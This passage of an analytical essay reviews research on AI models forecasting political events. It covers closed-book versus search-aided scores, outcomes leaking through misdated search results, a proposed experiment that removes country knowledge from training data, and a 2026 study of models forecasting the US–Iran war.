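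The researchers chose uncertain questions, too. Tao and colleagues left out any question that the market priced below 10% or above 90%. That makes sense for a test of forecasting skill, but it removes the questions that someone could answer from general knowledge. Suppose that a forecaster without any news faces 1,000 political questions. On 800 of them the event has a 3% chance, as the forecaster knows from base rates, and the other 200 are toss-ups. The expected score is

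0.8 × (0.03 × 0.97) + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.073.

If a market agrees with these probabilities, the filter removes all 800 easier questions, and the same forecaster scores 0.25 on the rest. Goel and colleagues similarly discarded questions that models could answer confidently with information from before June 2025. This may have removed most of the questions that could be answered with older knowledge.

Results from less selective tests fit this explanation. Without search, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.116 on the ForecastBench market questions. In Karkar and Chopra's study, GPT-5 got 84% of the geopolitical questions right without news and had a Brier score of 0.14. If 84% of those events didn't happen, someone who gave every event a 16% chance would have scored 0.13. GPT-5's score may therefore reflect little more than the general pattern that dramatic events seldom happen by a deadline,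 which is useful for forecasting but doesn't require understanding any particular country.

Most questions people ask about the near future of politics have unsurprising answers, which a closed-book model can often give. The questions that worry governments are more likely to be uncertain, and the experiments suggest that a model without recent facts is of little use for uncertain questions.

### Leaked outcomes

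Search can look far more valuable to AI forecasters than it is if the results accidentally reveal the answer. This happens easily when researchers ask models to "predict" past events using a search engine that is supposed to return only pages from before the forecast date. Goel and colleagues found an example involving the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics. A model was forecasting the silver medalist's country as of 30 January, and the search service Brave returned a page dated 9 January that already listed all three medalists. Someone had updated the page after the race, but it still carried the old date.

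Tao and colleagues measured the problem by repeating their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. Although they used the search services' date filters, the results from one service, Exa, nearly stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini scored 0.080 with those results and 0.224 on the same questions with results saved from Tavily before the outcomes were known, where lower scores are better. The market scored 0.176 across the whole set of questions.

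This is a reason to distrust many older claims about AI forecasting, but it doesn't explain the results above. Tao and colleagues saved their evidence in advance. Goel and colleagues used a fixed archive of articles and blocked the models' internet access. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained leaks. When they assumed that the system knew nothing about any question with several suspicious results, its score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Search helped most in their test on open markets, where leaks were impossible because nobody knew the outcomes yet.

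Outcomes can also leak into closed-book forecasts through the model's training data. GPT-6.1 Sol came out after most of the ForecastGym events, so Tao and colleagues checked for this. They found no sign of leakage in its closed-book score of 0.266.

### A test of first-principles deduction

None of these closed-book models reasoned from first principles. Their training text contains histories, constitutions, election results and years of news about nearly every country. On 2 November 2026, a model whose training data ended that spring could probably have named the five parties in De Wever's coalition, explained the king's powers and listed earlier Belgian governments that had fallen. Its training data wouldn't have covered the failed budget talks or the resignation. A closed-book test withholds the latest news but leaves much of what the model has learned about the actors, the rules and the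 shared expectations. The experiments therefore show how much recent news helps a forecaster that already has extensive area knowledge, but not how well general theory would do without that knowledge.

To learn that, researchers would have to remove the area knowledge as well. The most direct way would be to train two versions of a model, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text without anything about a few countries, such as Belgium, Nepal and Zambia. Both would then forecast the same political events in those countries.

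| Training text | What the model receives | What the score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Countries removed | Question only | General theory and knowledge of other countries |
| Countries removed | Question, actors, aims and rules | The same, with basic local data |
| Countries removed | Question, actors, aims, rules and latest news | The same, with most local data |
| Ordinary | Question only | General theory and area knowledge |
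| Ordinary | Question and latest news | General theory, area knowledge and news |

If first-principles deduction works, the model in the first row should clearly beat a base rate from other countries and improve when it has more time to reason. If area knowledge matters, the model in the fourth row should do much better than the one in the first. The third and fifth rows would show whether a short briefing can replace what a model learns from thousands of texts about a country.

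The experiment would be expensive, and it would be hard to remove everything a model could learn about a country. Belgium appears in texts about the European Union, the Congo and the First World War, from which a model could reconstruct some of what the researchers had deleted. Disguising the countries, as Green did with his conflicts, would be cheaper, but a disguise that hides the country well may also hide facts that the forecast depends on.

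In either version, the model's general theory would still come from text about real places. If it predicts that a small party will avoid an early election, it may have learned this from the Netherlands rather than deduced it from the party's interests. Harbeson likewise criticized political scientists for treating American patterns as universal. Deleting more countries from the training text would weaken this objection, but a model trained on no text about any country would hardly have a theory of politics to reason from.

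The test would also need many more political questions than ForecastGym had, and researchers shouldn't select them by market price. If two versions of the model differed by 0.02 in average Brier score, and the difference on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.15, researchers would need about 440 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ForecastGym had 41 questions outside sports and culture. Researchers would also have to read the model's reasoning, as they did in a 2026 study of AI models and a war, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model deduced its answer or remembered a similar case.

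## AI models reasoning about particular wars

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave five AI models the news from the first days of a war and asked what would happen next. They examined the models' reasoning as well as their scores.

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck American bases and Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. The models had finished training before the war, so their training data contained no accounts of it.

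### Eleven moments in eight days

Li and colleagues chose 11 points, from 27 February, the day before the attack, to 6 March, when Iran apologized to its neighbors. The points also included a halt to gas production in Qatar and the choice of Khamenei's son Mojtaba as the new leader. They were picked from news reports and from interviews with five people in the Middle East, who described the moments they remembered most vividly. For each point, the researchers wrote three to five checkable questions, 42 in all, and also asked five open questions, such as how the conflict would end.

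With each question, a model received articles from 12 news outlets, including Reuters, Al Jazeera and Fox News, published before that point. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, but the researchers limited the text to 480,000 characters, keeping the newest articles. If the average article length stayed the same, only about 310 articles fitted within that limit on 6 March. More than 1,600 had appeared in the previous week, so by then the models probably saw only the last day or two of news.

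An answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 also included later news. It was supposed to be based on articles from before the first strikes, but it named Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader and listed Iranian attacks that had not yet happened. A news site had probably updated a page without changing its date, a problem that Goel and colleagues also found with an Olympic race.

The questions also made the task easier, because the researchers wrote them after the events had begun and asked about possibilities that had turned out to matter. A forecaster on 27 February would have had to think of Cyprus or Qatar unprompted.

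### Scores by theme

Each model gave one probability for each question. The researchers counted an event as having happened if it occurred by the time they wrote the paper in mid-March, at least a week after the question's date. The score is 1 minus the average distance between the probability and the outcome, so higher is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.50.

| Theme | Questions | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Average |
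|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and new kinds of targets | 13 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Political signaling | 7 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| All | 42 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.58 for answering 70% and 0.70 for answering 100%. But the pattern across themes holds when the individual answers are converted to Brier scores, where lower is better. The scores are about 0.09 for both the outbreak and the economic questions, 0.16 for political signaling and 0.18 for the spread of the war.

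Li and colleagues conclude that the models are more reliable at tracing a war's economic and logistical effects than at interpreting the ambiguous intentions of many actors. The evidence is suggestive but thin. If the nine economic questions and the 20 on the war's spread and on signaling were independent samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The questions aren't really independent, since they all concern the same week.

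The themes also mix different kinds of questions. The models scored 0.90 on whether other countries would evacuate their citizens, which is classed as a question about the war's spread, and only 0.34 on whether international naval forces would escort merchant ships, which is classed as economic. But an escort mission depends on decisions by several governments, and counting that question as political would widen the gap from about 0.11 to 0.18.

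### A gas price and a treaty

On 2 March, after Qatar stopped producing liquefied natural gas, the researchers asked the models whether world gas prices would rise significantly. The models gave probabilities between 80% and 95%, and prices did rise. In its answer to a related question about shortages, GPT-5.4 wrote that if Qatari cargoes disappeared, "Europe would be pulled into a bidding war with Asia", and poorer buyers in South and Southeast Asia might run short first.

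This is close to a deduction from general theory. When a large seller leaves a market and buyers can't quickly use less, the price goes up, whoever the buyers are. The models lacked information about some of the latest events, especially how long the Qatari plants would stay shut. They could predict the direction of the price without this information, but not whether the price would double.

The same day, after damage to the Iranian nuclear site at Natanz, the researchers asked whether Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments. Gemini gave a 95% chance, on the grounds that a government facing an attempt at regime change would see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a liability. Claude gave 66%, even though its response described formal withdrawal as unlikely because it would invite further attacks. Its estimate may have covered commitments beyond the treaty. The five models averaged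 82%, but Iran had not withdrawn by the time the researchers finished.

Both arguments about the treaty rest on the assumption that Iran's leaders wanted to survive. They differ on whether leaving would help, which depends on who was making decisions after Khamenei's death and how much those people valued staying in the treaty. The models' answers also seem to leave out a useful fact that the models had, which is that the treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. Even if Iran had given notice that afternoon, it would still have been a member in mid-March.

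Economic reasoning also failed when the outcome depended on a political aim. In answers dated 28 February, GPT-5.4 rated a full closure of the Strait of Hormuz less likely than limited disruption, partly because a closure would hurt Iran too, and Claude gave it a 20% to 35% chance. But attacks on merchant ships soon closed the strait in practice, and *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models* (2026) dates the formal acknowledgment of this to 2 March. The flow of oil fell to about 12% of normal that month, according to *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026). In answers to the 1 March questions, the models argued that a government fighting for its existence would accept the loss of its own exports. They still assumed that actors weigh losses against gains, but they now put a much higher value on retaliation.

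### How long the war would last

Before the first strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution. They treated the American military buildup mainly as pressure for a deal. GPT-5.4's most likely scenario was a narrow nuclear agreement through Omani mediators, followed by technical talks in Vienna. Once the strikes began, the models predicted that the attackers would force Iran to negotiate. As the war reached more countries and the strait closed, they stopped predicting a settlement and instead predicted that both sides would pause from exhaustion.

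| Model | 27–28 February | 1–3 March | 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | De-escalation in 1–4 weeks, interim deal in 1–3 months | Informal pause in 1–3 weeks, fragile stability in 1–3 months | First real de-escalation in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ceasefire framework within 2–8 weeks | Pause in 3–8 weeks, preliminary talks in 3–6 months | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks |
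| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Decisive phase of 2–4 weeks | End of intense combat in 4–8 weeks | Intense pressure for 4–8 weeks, end of hostilities in 3–6 months |
| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | De-escalation in 2–6 weeks | Pause in 4–8 weeks | De-escalation in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict |

The paper is dated 18 March, so the models made these forecasts before the outcome was known. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, just under five weeks after the last set of answers. That was slightly later than GPT-5.4 had predicted on 6 March and within the range that Qwen and Kimi gave.

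The models were also right to doubt that a pause would settle the conflict. The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reported that an interim deal took effect on 18 June with key issues unresolved. Fighting resumed on 8 July. By August, two major diplomatic efforts had brought only temporary pauses, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). MacCammon's *The Iran peace deal expires — and the conflict enters a dangerous phase* (2026) described a war that had become a standoff over the Strait of Hormuz. Iran was still pressing its demands in early December, according to the headline of CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

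The models therefore did better on the general course of the war than on some of the specific political decisions. But their forecasts of its length were loose. A range of four to eight weeks covers many possible endings, and "frozen conflict" could describe a truce that holds for years or one that keeps breaking down. The researchers also summarized the models' long answers themselves. The war is not over, so some of the answers they marked wrong in March may still prove right.

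Li and colleagues didn't test the same models without the supplied news, so it is unknown how much the news contributed to these results. They also didn't compare the models with human forecasters.

### Earlier tests with and without recent reports

An older study did make the comparison with and without news. Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, asked GPT-4 and Llama-2 to forecast violence one month ahead in five countries between 2020 and 2024. The models had to choose between escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace, and to estimate the number of deaths. In one condition they had only what they had learned in training. In the other they also received a summary of news from the previous three months, measures of its tone, and weekly death counts. GPT-4's results were:

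| Country | Correct labels without reports | Correct labels with reports | Average error in deaths without reports | Average error in deaths with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 27% | 27% | 447 | 447 |
| Sudan | 75% | 73% | 513 | 518 |
| Somalia | 17% | 14% | 326 | 363 |
| Israel | 41% | 38% | 218 | 94 |
| Iran | 47% | 34% | 176 | 97 |

Reports did not raise GPT-4's share of correct labels in any country. Its 75% for Sudan without reports is weak evidence of skill, because its detailed scores there match those of a forecaster who gives the same label every month. With reports, it began to distinguish some months from others. This improved its score on a measure that gives each label equal weight, although it got slightly fewer months right. Reports had inconsistent effects on Llama-2, raising its share of correct labels from 5% to 41% in Somalia but lowering it from 39% to 25%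 in Sudan.

GPT-4's improvement for Israel may be a mistake, because its published scores with reports are identical, to the last decimal, to Llama-2's scores without them. GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are also the same with and without reports, so either the reports made no difference or the results with reports were never entered in the table.

Many of the outcomes may have been in the training data as well. The paper's footnote for GPT-4 links to GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of September 2023 according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025). If the study used GPT-4o, about three-quarters of the months it covered came before the cutoff. Nemkova and colleagues didn't score the later months separately. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since both models are long out of date.

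*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) extended the work to 22 countries, again with older models and without separating months before and after their training cutoffs. The models had to predict whether deaths would rise at least 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. In seven countries that English-language media rarely cover, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, Llama-3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases. In Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which get far more coverage for each violent event, GPT-4o never predicted escalation, although it occurred five times.

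A simple statistical model, given only recent patterns of violence and not the country's name, did better overall. It scored 0.40 on a measure that combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of escalations that were caught. Llama scored 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33. The statistical model's result fits the finding from conflict early-warning systems that recent violence is the best predictor. Giving GPT-4o three months of event counts cut its score to 0.17, which shows that a model can use local data badly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the statistical model also had death counts and more recent figures.

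### Why political questions might be harder

In other tests, models did better on politics than on economics. Karkar and Chopra's models got most geopolitical questions right without news, but only 40% to 56% of financial ones. Lu gave 12 models news summaries for 334 questions, and all but one forecast politics better than economics. OpenAI's o3, for example, had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics.

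The form of the questions probably explains much of this reversal. Lu suggests that models struggle with economic questions about numerical thresholds, such as whether inflation will be between 2% and 3%. One of Karkar and Chopra's questions, posed when the S&P 500 share index was near 6,000, was whether it would be above 6,050 on a certain day. Economic theory is little help in answering such a question. The questions in the war study were mostly about whether a large shock would push prices or trade in the obvious direction. A similarly easy political question would be whether governments will condemn an invasion.

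Some of the gap in the war study may still be real, for at least three possible reasons. One is that theories of politics are weaker than theories of markets. A rule about supply and price gives one answer for almost any group of buyers, while theories of how leaders behave under attack can support predictions of either defiance or restraint. If this is the main problem, a model that reasons better or finds a better theory should narrow the gap even with the same articles.

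The models could have reasoned better even without more news. On 27 February, GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance of direct American strikes on Iran and a 60% chance that the United States would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. These outcomes are close to being alternatives, so their probabilities should add up to about 100% at most, but every model's pair came to more than 120%. This may be partly because the second question asked what the United States "could" do, and because the models answered the two questions separately.

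Another possible reason is limited data. The models had plenty of text about Iranian politics but little evidence of what the surviving leaders had said to one another in private. If so, a stronger model would gain little from the same articles, while better sources would improve even an ordinary model. *ForecastAgentSearch* (Cai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a team of AI agents for each question, with specialists in, say, Saudi culture or oil markets. The paper reports no results yet, so it's unclear whether such specialists would supply missing facts or just more opinions about the same news.

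It may also be that nobody in Tehran had decided on the treaty by 2 March, and that the decision depended on what other people did next. Neither better reasoning nor inside information would then have justified a confident forecast. If many political questions are like this, stronger models should move their probabilities toward the middle, and until a decision is close, their scores should stop improving well short of perfect. The models' average of 82% on the treaty looks too high for an open question, although one miss can't prove that it was.

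Evidence on stronger models is limited. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 prediction-market questions without any news. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.216 for the base rate, and newer versions were no better than older ones. The lack of improvement is more consistent with forecasts being limited by thin data or real indeterminacy than by weak theory, but the versions were only months apart. On 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, but results from so few questions can be unstable.

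To settle the matter, researchers would have to save the news of a later crisis as it happens, from several sources of different quality, and give it to weaker and stronger models that had all finished training before the crisis began. Testing today's models on the questions from March 2026 wouldn't settle it, because their training data may include the war.
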